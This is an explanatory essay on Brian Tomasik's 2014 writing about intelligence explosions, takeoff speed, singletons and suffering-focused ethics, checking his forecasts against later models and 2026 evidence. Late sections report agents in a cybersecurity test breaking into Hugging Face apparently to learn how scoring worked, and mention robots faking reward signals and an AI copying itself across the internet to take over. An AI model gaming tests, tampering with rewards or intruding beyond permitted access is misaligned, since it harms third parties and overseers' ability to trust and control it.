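# Brian Tomasik's "Thoughts on Robots, AI, and Intelligence Explosion"

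## The essay, its author and the debate it entered

In May 2014 the American researcher Brian Tomasik wrote a long essay on how advanced artificial intelligence might arrive and what that would mean for people whose main moral aim is to reduce suffering. It was earlier titled "Thoughts on Robots, AI, and Intelligence Explosion". An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability that comes from AI systems improving AI. The essay is now online as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). Part of it contributes to a debate over whether machines would overtake people in days or in decades. The rest is about whether AI under human control would cause less suffering than AI outside it, a question hardly anyone in that debate had raised.

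### Tomasik and suffering-focused ethics

Tomasik earned a computer science degree from Swarthmore College in 2009 and then worked at Microsoft, where he applied statistics and machine learning to search ranking for Bing. His doubts in the essay about sudden leaps in AI draw partly on his experience there that data matter more than clever algorithms. He gave away a substantial share of his pay while at Microsoft. In 2013 he left to do research on suffering and co-founded the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk.

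By then he had been publishing essays on his own website for seven years, at first under the pseudonym Alan Dawrst. The best known, "The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering" (2009), argues that wild animals vastly outnumber those kept by humans and that many of them suffer from hunger, parasites or predators. He later asked similar questions about insects, simple learning programs and even video game characters. He thought that each might matter only a tiny amount, but that there could be a great many of them.

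Tomasik has an unusual view of consciousness. He thinks it is a label that people apply to physical processes, not a separate property that a system either has or lacks. The label is a bit like "justice" in that it has no sharp boundaries. On this view, nobody can settle whether a program deserves moral concern just by looking for a special ingredient in it. This leaves room for his worry about suffering subroutines, which are processes inside a larger computer system that might themselves suffer.

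Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. The best known is negative utilitarianism, which seeks to minimize total suffering and counts each individual's suffering equally. Milder versions also value happiness or equality but give suffering more weight, whereas many ordinary utilitarians hold that happiness can cancel an equal amount of suffering. Many people feel that there is no duty to create a happy person but that there is a duty not to create one whose life would be miserable, and defenders of the priority appeal to this asymmetry. Tomasik's own version depends on consent. If someone in the middle of an agony would agree to continue in return for later happiness, that happiness can outweigh the agony, but if they would refuse however much happiness they were offered, nothing can. He admits that the test is hard to apply to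 creatures that cannot express a preference, and that his view ultimately rests on moral intuition.

These values change what a person wants from AI. Most writing on AI safety treats human extinction, and the loss of a flourishing future in space, as the main things to avoid. Tomasik would rather nobody colonized space, because he expects colonization to enormously increase the number of minds and therefore the amount of suffering. Someone who shares that view (a suffering reducer) can't simply adopt the conclusions of people who want our descendants to flourish in space.

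### Versions and dates

According to the header on the Center on Long-Term Risk page, the essay was first written on 14 May 2014 and last updated on 3 January 2019. The date of the title change is uncertain. The old title still appears in the essay's web address, and a catalogue entry for Tomasik (2014), *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, pairs the new title with the original date, so the entry doesn't show when the title changed.

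Over those years Tomasik mostly added to the essay and kept the older paragraphs, so passages from different years appear side by side, often without dates. In February 2015 he added a note under his remarks on public awareness of AI, saying that he had written them mostly in May 2014 and that the wave of publicity had since come far sooner than he imagined. In a November 2015 note, he wrote that he was leaning even further toward expecting slow, incremental progress. He also noted that he had written most of his section on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that works on the dangers of advanced AI, in late 2014 and early 2015, and that it was not fully up to date.

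The other passages can be dated only by what they cite. Tomasik's discussion of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, quotes commentary from 2016 and 2017, so it can't belong to the first version. He drafted the part on intelligence explosions before the reply to Nick Bostrom that follows it, and before he learned that a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* covered much of the same material, even using the same symbols in a differential equation. The book didn't reach American readers until the first week of September 2014, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Superintelligence reading group* (2014).

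The summary at the top of the web version uses the term "rogue AI", while the abstract in the catalogue uses "controlled" and "uncontrolled" AI, which Tomasik says in a footnote he prefers. He found "friendly AI" confusing because it doesn't specify whose interests the AI is friendly to. "Controlled" means only that some group of humans has control, and he liked that the term allows for the group to be evil.

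This matters most for the forecasts. A prediction about what AI will or won't do soon may have been written before newspapers were covering the deep-learning boom or several years into it, so a quotation dated "2014" may have the wrong date.

### Takeoff, and who ends up in charge

"Takeoff" is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In a hard takeoff, this happens quickly, and one AI or project pulls far ahead of everyone else. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a description of a hard takeoff by the economist Robin Hanson, who does not believe in the scenario. In Hanson's description, a small team with a single AI system and tiny resources by global standards finds a big innovation in the software's architecture. The team applies it, and then the team and its AI race ahead.

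A soft takeoff is a gradual transition in which much of society changes along with the AI. Tomasik imagines one that starts with the digital assistants of 2014. By 2035 the assistants predict their users' wishes so well that people leave them on autopilot for mundane tasks. By 2065 they do most of what a human secretary does, and by 2095 they are more or less copies of their owners, and some owners have dozens. Courts hold owners responsible for their assistants' mistakes. People grow more careful, but competition keeps pushing them to hand over more work.

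The same story then shows two ways power might be arranged. In 2110 the world moves too fast for biological humans, and assistants with different owners run most of it and come into conflict with each other. This is a multipolar outcome, in which several AIs, or the groups behind them, hold comparable power. In 2130 the countries that assistants lead set up a world government to avoid damaging wars. This is a singleton, a single decision-making order that controls the world. A singleton need not be one machine, and it can also arise by force. In another of Tomasik's scenarios, China beats the United States in a robot war in 2085, and the other countries come under its control a year later. Tomasik did not offer these scenarios as predictions, and he said he expected most of the war story to be wrong.

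Even if a fast takeoff makes a singleton more likely, Tomasik thought one plausible in the long run after a slow start too. He reasoned that a computer, unlike a human king, can reprogram its servants to want to obey, so whoever gathers central power is unlikely to lose it from within. He added that a singleton is stable and competition is not, though an agreement between factions that still disagree could break down. He also suspected that speed was the wrong question for anyone trying to help, and that the important one was whether control would rest with the few developers of a "seed AI", a starter system able to improve itself, or with society at large. If the developers had control, one should try to influence them, whereas institutions and politics would matter much more if society did.

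### The argument up to 2014

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made this idea central to his view of the future. In late 2008 he and Hanson debated it in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is the participants' word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

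Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to spend millions on a set of tools that help to improve one another. It would keep the main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be tools for making better tools, and whose team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Few groups have had such a head start. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up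 across a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input again or changes the competitor's own structure. He used this, and the cumulative advantage it brings, to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. I think the reply has some force, because Engelbart's engineers had better tools each year but the same brains. It also means that the case Hanson found in the history of technology can't settle the question, since nobody had yet built the kind of system Yudkowsky was talking about. In his 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky named the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability a mind gains by using its ability to improve itself. The wiki entry *AI Takeoff*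 lists other reasons he gave for expecting a hard takeoff. Large stocks of resources might be ready for an AI to use, and the small genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans had made a huge difference in what they can do.

In *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Bostrom described several routes to a fast or fairly fast takeoff and leaned toward the view that an intelligence explosion is likely. Tomasik answered him point by point, calling himself a devil's advocate for a soft takeoff.

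### How Tomasik changed his mind

In the autumn of 2005, a friend pointed Tomasik to *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Tomasik found it astonishing but assumed, as his peers did, that Kurzweil was crazy. In 2006 he discovered Bostrom and Yudkowsky and began to follow MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He took the institute's ideas more seriously than Kurzweil's, but was embarrassed to mention it because its name began with "Singularity".

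Studying machine learning at first made Tomasik more sceptical. The programs looked to him like "just a bunch of hacks", and neural networks like a more elaborate form of an old statistical method. From about 2008, cognitive science changed his view, because the brain's own algorithms could look just as dumb when examined closely. If brains and these programs differed only in degree, people might be able to build general intelligence by combining a lot of narrow AI in the right ways.

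Tomasik long sided with Yudkowsky on takeoff because, he says, he respected Yudkowsky's opinions and had not thought hard about the details. In early 2014 another friend objected that computing power severely limits human-level minds, so advances would be slow and would spread through society instead of staying with one team of developers. Tomasik read more and came to think this view was "pretty likely to be correct". He wrote the essay that May, soon after changing his mind. Because he had held the earlier opinion largely on trust, his giving it up is rather weak evidence against it, and the new view has to be judged on its arguments. He also says his views might change again, and mentions that he once thought the most likely result of AI research was an AI whose goal was to make paperclips, the stock example of a pointless goal for a machine.

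### What he claimed, and the gap he saw

Tomasik expected AI to change society gradually, through the work of many people. He thought machines with fully human abilities were probably many decades away, but he did not rule out a hard takeoff. He also thought a slow transition could be dangerous. Even without an intelligence explosion, machines might first become trading partners, then put people out of business by being more productive, and eventually take political power as well.

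Tomasik also rejected the idea that an uncontrolled AI would end suffering by killing everything that can suffer. Such an AI would probably spread into space, and its robot workers, scientific simulations and internal processes might suffer. Humans in control might show more empathy, but they might also want far more simulated minds. He slightly favored human control and put further research on the comparison at the top of his list of projects. Meanwhile, he thought people trying to reduce suffering should stay involved with AI and look for changes that people with other values could also accept.

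When he wrote that first version, Tomasik had found no detailed analysis of how people motivated mainly by preventing suffering should approach these issues, and he called this "a serious gap". He thought the well-known figures in AI safety had left it open because reducing suffering was not their dominant priority. Others have since worked on it. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, another essay from the institute's site, argues for working on AI partly because some AI scenarios may bring large amounts of suffering. But in *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding reports that people have debated at some length whether human control would lead to more or less suffering and have reached no clear consensus.

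## Theoretical arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

The case for a hard takeoff usually rests on the idea that progress becomes different in kind once AI systems take over improving AI. In his essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk site, Tomasik expressed this idea as two equations so that he could examine it critically. In both, I is the intelligence of AI systems and t is time.

Tomasik thought that many of the arguments for an intelligence explosion relied on a feedback loop in which AI systems design their successors. While people build AI, intelligence I grows at a rate dI/dt = c, where c is a constant level of human engineering ability, so growth is linear. Once AI systems design their successors, the growth rate is proportional to the intelligence already reached, dI/dt = kI, so growth is exponential.

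Tomasik objected that the constants might matter as well as the shape of the curve. In an invented example, which is not Tomasik's, AI stands at 100 on some scale and human engineers add 10 points a year. If AI systems took over the job, they would improve each year by k times their current level. With k = 0.02, they would start by adding only 2 points a year and would stay below the engineers' line for about 133 years. With k = 0.05, they would stay below it for about 25 years. With k = 0.5, they would start at 50 points a year and lead from the beginning. At k = 0.1, they would start out exactly as fast as the engineers, so with any lower value they would fall behind at first. Even if self-improvement is exponential, then, how soon it overtakes human engineering depends on how big k is and whether it stays the same.

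### Why growth might slow

Tomasik doubted that machines gaining the ability to modify themselves would be a special turning point. People could already read and edit the source code of AI systems, and they were far smarter than those systems. Improving something much dumber than yourself is usually easier than improving your equal, so if anything, an intelligence explosion should already have been under way. He compared the AI of his day to a company chasing the market leader. Such a company knows what to aim for and whose designs to take apart, but an AI in the lead would have nobody to copy.

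This argument has some merit. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for AI systems that surpass them. But they also describe how models in mathematics and coding now learn from whether their own attempts succeed, which requires a reliable test but not a smarter teacher. Tomasik also compares how hard the job is for each builder without accounting for the number of builders. A harder job can still go faster if millions of AI workers are doing it.

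Tomasik next objected that the problems themselves may get harder, using examples from Hanson. Students learn how to learn, yet the value of extra schooling eventually declines. Average IQ scores rose at a steady rate over the last century. Computers made engineers much more capable, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power for the same money, didn't speed up, because chips became harder to design as the engineers got better.

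Each extra worker also contributes less than the last, since workers have to coordinate and some tasks can't be split. The parts of a system that don't improve will limit the progress of the parts that do. Tomasik quoted the AI researcher François Chollet on such bottlenecks and compared them to Liebig's law of the minimum, the rule in biology that the scarcest resource limits growth.

These are all reasons to expect k to fall as I rises, but we can't tell from them how fast. Moore's law is evidence for both sides, because it involved both feedback and rising difficulty, and the result was decades of steady exponential growth.

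### Bostrom's arguments and Tomasik's replies

Chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* models the growth rate of intelligence as "optimization power", the skilled effort going into a system, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making the system smarter. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, lists Bostrom's three takeoff speeds as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), and slow (decades or centuries). Tomasik condensed the chapter into six arguments. His paraphrases are mostly fair, but Bostrom's own versions often include conditions that Tomasik drops.

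The first argument is that one missing insight might allow dramatic progress. Tomasik looked for precedents and found few, the closest being the acquisition of nuclear weapons. Neural networks were developed in stages, and even the most groundbreaking advances in machine learning might cut error rates by half, far short of the many orders of magnitude that a hard takeoff needs. But Bostrom's version of the argument is narrower. He imagined a single insight eluding programmers for a long time while everything else became ready, so that finding it would make the whole system work at once. Tomasik's list of modest advances doesn't quite answer this. His better reply is that he doubts general intelligence has a set of parts that must all be in place before any of it works. Evolution has trouble producing systems like that, so human intelligence probably grew gradually, and he expected partial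 versions of general AI to upend society many times before the full version arrived.

Bostrom also described an AI with two subsystems, one specialized and one general. The general one contributes nothing until it overtakes the other, and then the whole system suddenly improves. Tomasik thought it absurd that developers would not see this coming, since they "live and breathe performance numbers". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes the more fundamental objection that the sudden rise happens only if the general subsystem is already improving very fast, which is what Bostrom needed to prove.

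The second argument is that an AI might cross a threshold and absorb huge amounts of content, such as the internet. Bostrom pictured a machine with a ten-year-old's comprehension reading the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Tomasik replied that humanity as a whole has already read most of the internet, since people wrote it. He also asked why an earlier system with a six-year-old's comprehension wouldn't have read it first. A reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* made almost the same point. Bostrom limited his claim to an AI that reaches human level before digesting this material, and said only that it would become at least weakly superintelligent, which is less than the world-conquering machine Tomasik had in mind. Still, Tomasik seems to have been right that less capable systems would do the reading first. Chan and colleagues report that AI progress has historically relied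 heavily on internet data, so AI systems began reading it long before any had human ability.

The third argument is that funding for hardware could multiply once a system reaches human level. Tomasik allowed for a factor of 10, or maybe 50 in an all-out arms race, which he said would turn one human-level AI into 50. Bostrom wrote of several orders of magnitude, depending on how little hardware the project used at first. He said a program that ran on a personal computer could grow by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, but that nobody could cheaply scale up a project that already needed supercomputers.

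Tomasik's reply looks weak here because it starts from a single copy of the AI. According to Chan and colleagues, if AI reached expert level at roughly today's running costs, the computers available to a single leading developer today could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers without new funding. Bostrom called this situation a "hardware overhang", and Tomasik's six paraphrases leave it out.

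The fourth argument is that researchers may work harder and more may join the field. Tomasik expected the rush to begin well before human-level AI, because companies and militaries would not ignore a machine that was nearly human-level. New recruits would also need years of experience before they could produce cutting-edge work. *Superintelligence 6* discusses renewable energy, where public funding in rich countries jumped around 1980 after the oil crisis. Its charts of technical progress show surprisingly little response, and some of the lines are almost straight. This is only mild support for Tomasik, because it is one example from a field with long construction times.

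The fifth argument is that a feedback loop makes growth exponential once the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, a point Bostrom called the crossover. Tomasik answered that the world economy and Moore's law also have positive feedback and haven't exploded. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes an account of Intel that supports this reply. Intel uses its chips to design better chips, so its output directly improves its own abilities, but it has not taken off.

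But Tomasik's paraphrase understates how fast growth could be in Bostrom's model, where it is exponential only if recalcitrance stays constant. In Bostrom's other example, the AI gets easier to improve as it gets smarter. Before the crossover, people working at a constant rate double its ability every 18 months. After the crossover, the AI's own work adds to theirs, so the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Ability rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover and, in the model, becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom offered this as an illustration and said that physical limits would intervene.

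The 18 months came roughly from Moore's law. But the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad points out that the effort put into improving hardware was rising all along. If it took ever more engineers to keep up the doublings, recalcitrance was not falling as the example requires.

Finally, Tomasik attributes to Bostrom the argument that a single project might pull ahead of the rest of the world because most of the world's talent isn't focused on that project's system. Bostrom does make the point about focus in the chapter, but Tomasik added the conclusion, and Bostrom discusses whether one project could win in his next chapter. Tomasik thought the answer depended on how much progress a given number of people can make. About 15 people spent roughly four years building Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, using tools that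 millions of others had made, and Watson was a far smaller advance than a hard takeoff requires. J. Storrs Hall argued that an AI trying to become a superpower alone would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, and would do better to specialize and trade. Tomasik found this fairly convincing, but he thought that an AI of only human ability might still take over by copying itself across the internet, without an intelligence explosion.

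Søren Elverlin, the contact person for the online *AISafety.com Reading Group*, answered these six replies in a video. Tomasik wrote in a note added to the essay that he agreed with some of Elverlin's points and disagreed with others, but he didn't specify which.

### Digital speed and the village idiot

Tomasik conceded that speed and copying are perhaps the strongest arguments for a takeoff that looks rapid to human observers. If a human-level AI thought 10,000 times faster than a person and its output rose in proportion, it would do the work of 10,000 engineers. Tomasik expected far more than 10,000 people to be working on AI by then, so one such machine wouldn't dominate, but with enough hardware it could be copied until it did. Progress might still require many years of thinking, yet happen extremely fast in calendar time.

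Tomasik replied that any rich and technically advanced group close behind the leader could speed up in the same way, and that by then people would also have fast, slightly less capable AI systems on their side. For example, in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, an automatic circuit breaker stopped a spiral that was moving too fast for people to follow. Hanson added that faster minds might raise output once without raising its growth rate afterwards. Tomasik accepted that even a one-time boost could radically change the balance of power between humans and machines.

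The other argument he rated among the strongest is Yudkowsky's, that a village idiot and Einstein are almost neighbors in the space of possible brain designs, even though people think of them as opposite ends of a scale. An AI might therefore take a long time to reach the village idiot's level and very little time to pass Einstein's. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case from history, arguing that evolution took twenty million years to get from animals with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, and people took only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons.

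Tomasik distrusted the comparison of dates because most of those twenty million years of selection went into traits other than intelligence. He also noted, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that our ancestors' brains had grown to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's before language, cooking or farming appeared. Most of the human takeoff therefore came from culture, which builds up slowly. But he accepted the main point, that small changes to a brain can make a huge difference in a world full of information.

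Tomasik's remaining objection was that the village idiot doesn't work alone. One Einstein with a million village idiots to help will get much further than one Einstein, and people with good software are already in that position. If unaided human intelligence is 1 and an AI able to build smarter AI is 2, tools take us gradually through 1.1, 1.2 and so on. This is a good reason to think that human-level AI will arrive in a world already used to powerful machines, but a weaker reason to think that progress after that will be slow. Tomasik guessed that going from human-level AI to something much smarter than all of humanity would take at least years, if not decades, because the improvements needed are immense and hardware would limit them. Bostrom's moderate takeoff also allows for years, so their views were closer than the words "hard" and "soft" suggest.

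Yudkowsky's argument is about the distance between two designs. Estimating how long it would take to get from one to the other requires knowing the returns on cognitive reinvestment, and in 2014 neither side had a good estimate of them.

### Forethought's estimate of the feedback

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) imagine an AI company that has fully automated its own research. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are as capable as that researcher but think 30 times as fast. Its stock of computers never grows. Better software provides more research labor, which then improves the software further.

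The key quantity is r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software counts as doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same computers. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Tomasik's second equation, with its fixed k, is the case where r is exactly 1.

Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate for computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They raise this to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable systems, and to 4 to account for improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning. They then lower it to 3 because the supply of computers for experiments would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because there would be no new scales of hardware on which to find easy gains, and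 to 1.2 because returns tend to get worse as a field matures. They treat 1.2 as the median and set the range from a third of that to three times that, or 0.4 to 3.6.

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates follows from that range. They spread the probability evenly across it on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58% above 1. Without the last correction, about 74% would be above 1. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few adjustments that could reasonably have been different, and Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

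Acceleration in the median case is also mild. With r at 1.2 and their median penalty for parallel work, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. With r at 3.6 it would take 14% less, and with r at 0.4, 37% more. They also assume that r falls as software approaches its ultimate limits, so a starting value of 1.2 drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to those limits.

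Much of the speed in Davidson and Houlden's estimates comes from the initial jump, when full automation makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They give about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten would. They credit software with half of recent progress, so if software progress simply stayed eight times faster for a year, that would amount to four years of overall progress. This is close to Hanson's one-time boost, but it would still be a very rapid change.

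### Which objections survive

The model quantifies two of Tomasik's objections. The value of r already accounts for problems getting harder, and the estimate suggests that software may improve fast enough to compensate. But the range extends down to 0.4, so his view remains quite plausible. Chan and colleagues cite newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and there were no other obstacles, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

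One of Davidson and Houlden's calculations also shows diminishing returns to extra researchers. In it, 30 times as many researchers make progress only 2.8 times faster, while researchers who think 30 times faster make it 5.5 times faster. Together, these changes provide 900 times the labor but make progress only about 15 times faster. Tomasik expected greater returns. He suspected that AI research would go at least ten times faster with 10 to 50 times the funding, though funding buys computers as well as people.

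The model mostly assumes away bottlenecks. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) focuses on whether thinking and computing power are complements, meaning that plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. If they are, the loop will stall when researchers run short of computers for their experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that extra thinking can always compensate to some extent. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that it's unclear whether they do. They also found no direct evidence on how much slow steps, such as training runs that can take three months or more, would delay progress. The model also leaves out rivals, so it can't be used to answer Tomasik's point that others could speed up too.

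Davidson and Houlden also assume that every research task is automated from the start. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead has AI take over the tasks gradually. An explosion then requires two things. AI systems must get cheaper to run for the work they can already do, or there will be too little automated labor. They must also keep learning new tasks, or the work left to humans will slow everything else down. Each requirement has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for the spread to new tasks, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

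The tasks that only people can do look like a smaller obstacle than efficiency, which had the lower returns in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, although those tasks are an obvious candidate for the bottleneck Tomasik expected. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, but the model leaves out the computers needed for experiments, so it doesn't test whether they would be a bottleneck. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten.

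## Forecasts of timing, takeoff and control compared with events to 2026

Tomasik's equations and his replies to Bostrom could not settle how fast AI would advance, but he also put dates and probabilities on some of his views, and twelve years later we can check a few of them. His long timelines and his soft takeoff need separate tests because one could be right and the other wrong. For example, AI could reach human level within a decade and still spread gradually afterwards.

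### The forecasts and their dates

In the essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk site, Tomasik gave about a 75% chance that people would build at least human-level AI within about 300 years, barring a major disaster such as a nuclear war. Later in the essay, he wrote that he would be surprised to see artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human breadth of ability, within 50 years, and that his median estimate was about 90 years. Neither passage is dated. If counted from the first version in 2014, the 50 years end in 2064 and the median falls in 2104; if counted from the last revision in 2019, those years become 2069 and 2109.

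Tomasik knew that most experts expected AGI sooner. The surveys Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* had a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*. Tomasik also argued for modesty about any such date, because his own estimates for coding projects were often wrong by a factor of two and sometimes by four or even ten. A twofold error in his 90-year median would put AGI in 2059 and a fourfold error would put it in about 2036, so by his own reasoning AGI before 2064 shouldn't have been much of a surprise.

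In November 2015 Tomasik added that AI over the coming century would probably develop more like the internet than like unified agents. He expected people to have vastly more powerful software tools long before they had competent autonomous agents, because common-sense behavior was much harder to create than a tool for one domain. He concluded that AGI was very far away, and that work on it might matter somewhat less than he had thought.

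Tomasik's probabilities for takeoff and control come from a table in *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, on his website. He gave 70% to a soft takeoff and 72% to a singleton of some sort eventually controlling Earth, and described most of the table's numbers as quick intuitive guesses. Both figures date from 2015 or earlier, because his friend Pablo Stafforini copied them from an earlier version of the table into *My beliefs*, which Stafforini's *My beliefs, updated* dates to 2015. The later version of the table cites a 2016 paper, so Tomasik revised it in 2016 or afterwards. Between the two versions, he lowered his probability that people would ever build human-level AGI, barring major disruptions, from 90% to 80%, because reading more neuroscience had made the problem look harder to him.

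### Takeoff views and software experience

In 2014, for his site Reducing Suffering, Tomasik plotted how hard or soft a takeoff various people expected against their years of work on commercial software. He wanted to compare people who build real systems with people who analyze AI mathematically or philosophically. Of the 23 people he lists, those with long experience mostly expect a softer takeoff.

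Tomasik's plot is very weak evidence, as he said. He put it together in a few hours, mainly from people whose views he already knew. He counted Bill Gates's 33 years at Microsoft as about 20 because Gates had spent much of that time on business. He placed Elon Musk among the believers in a hard takeoff because Musk predicted AGI within a few years and was very worried about what would follow. But that view is mostly about when AGI will arrive, and Tomasik warns on the same page against confusing the timing of AGI with the speed of what follows.

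Age also complicates the comparison. Tomasik noticed that people around MIRI, who gave hard takeoffs a relatively high probability, were mostly in their 20s and 30s, and that their opponents were somewhat older. Older people have had more time to write software, so the plot can't be used to separate the effect of experience from that of generation. Even a real link between experience and views on takeoff wouldn't show who is right. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told Tomasik that people can be too close to something to see the big picture, and gave the example of Uber drivers, who never seemed worried about self-driving cars when he asked them.

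Surveys are a better guide to expert opinion. In one that Tomasik cited, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and 75% within 30 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported medians of 10% and 60% for a similar question. Most experts therefore thought a very fast takeoff unlikely. But when asked about an argument that a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, the median respondent in the 2023 survey gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct.

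### The timelines

Tomasik's timelines have held up poorly. The best measure of this is the 50% time horizon, which the evaluation group METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model can complete half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. By January 2026 it was 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In a November 2026 report on the abilities that matter for AI research, METR reported a horizon of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new and harder tasks.

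METR also found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. A LessWrong post from early 2026, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, had already reported that rate and put annual growth before 2024 at about threefold. Its author expected progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed as of November.

These are largely software tasks, the new ones have checkable answers, and a model that succeeds only half the time is unreliable. Models seem weaker when answers are hard to check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans.

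The forecast is still open, and AGI could in principle take until 2064. But AI already does several days of skilled engineering work, so AGI arriving in the next 38 years would hardly be surprising. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, experts gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, later than Tomasik's median. Because two nearly identical questions produced such different dates, measurements of what AI can do are more useful than the surveys.

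Tomasik's two dated scenarios, which he didn't intend as predictions, also suggest how slowly he imagined things going. In the commercial one, Google searches in 2024 start to give Google a sense of the searcher's mood and personality. In the military one, robots start faking their own reward signals in 2065, once they are smart enough to tinker with their programming. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. This is a milder form of the same kind of problem as faking a reward, and it happened 39 years before the date in his scenario.

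### Why he expected AGI to take so long

Tomasik's timelines were long partly because he thought AI lacked some essential abilities. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo didn't impress him much, because a Go board is small, fully visible and allows only a limited number of moves. In the real world, there are more ways to print a line of fewer than 50 letters than there are atoms in the observable universe. He thought AI would need common sense and the ability to plan at several levels of abstraction, and he doubted that developers could get around this by "scaling up deep reinforcement learning or something". He still expected deep learning to remain a big component of AI.

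In a footnote, Tomasik considered a program that learns to be funny by printing letters and getting a reward whenever a human judge laughs. It would print garbage more or less forever. He recognized that training a language model first would make the program's output mostly coherent, but he thought that this and a few similar tricks would turn a general problem into a narrow one. Companies have since built their general-purpose systems in roughly this way, by training a language model and then applying reinforcement learning. Tomasik dismissed the approach because he was thinking of a small statistical model of word sequences. He didn't foresee that a model trained on enough text would pick up much of the common sense he thought was missing.

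Tomasik was also wrong about what companies would want. He thought Google was many decades from an AGI with the intelligence of a mammal, partly because reinforcement learning, which he considered the kind of machine learning closest to AGI, was one of the least used commercially. He doubted that companies would have much incentive to build highly autonomous AI and thought the work better suited to universities or governments, though he allowed that Google might be an exception. By 2026 reinforcement learning had become a major part of how companies train their models, and OpenAI was running more than a thousand autonomous agents in a single test. Tomasik gave a 62% chance that a government would build the first human-level AGI, which is still undecided, but companies are well ahead. Stafforini lowered his estimate from 60% in 2015 to 35% by November 2020.

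### What he got right

Tomasik did much better on the order of events. He expected partial versions of general AI to be useful, and companies to sell them as soon as they showed even modest gains. This happened with language models, which the public was using while they still made basic mistakes. He also wrote that machines were already superhuman in some areas and far below people in others, and that there would be no single moment when they caught up everywhere. Models that can do days of programming but can't reliably pick the better of two research proposals fit this description.

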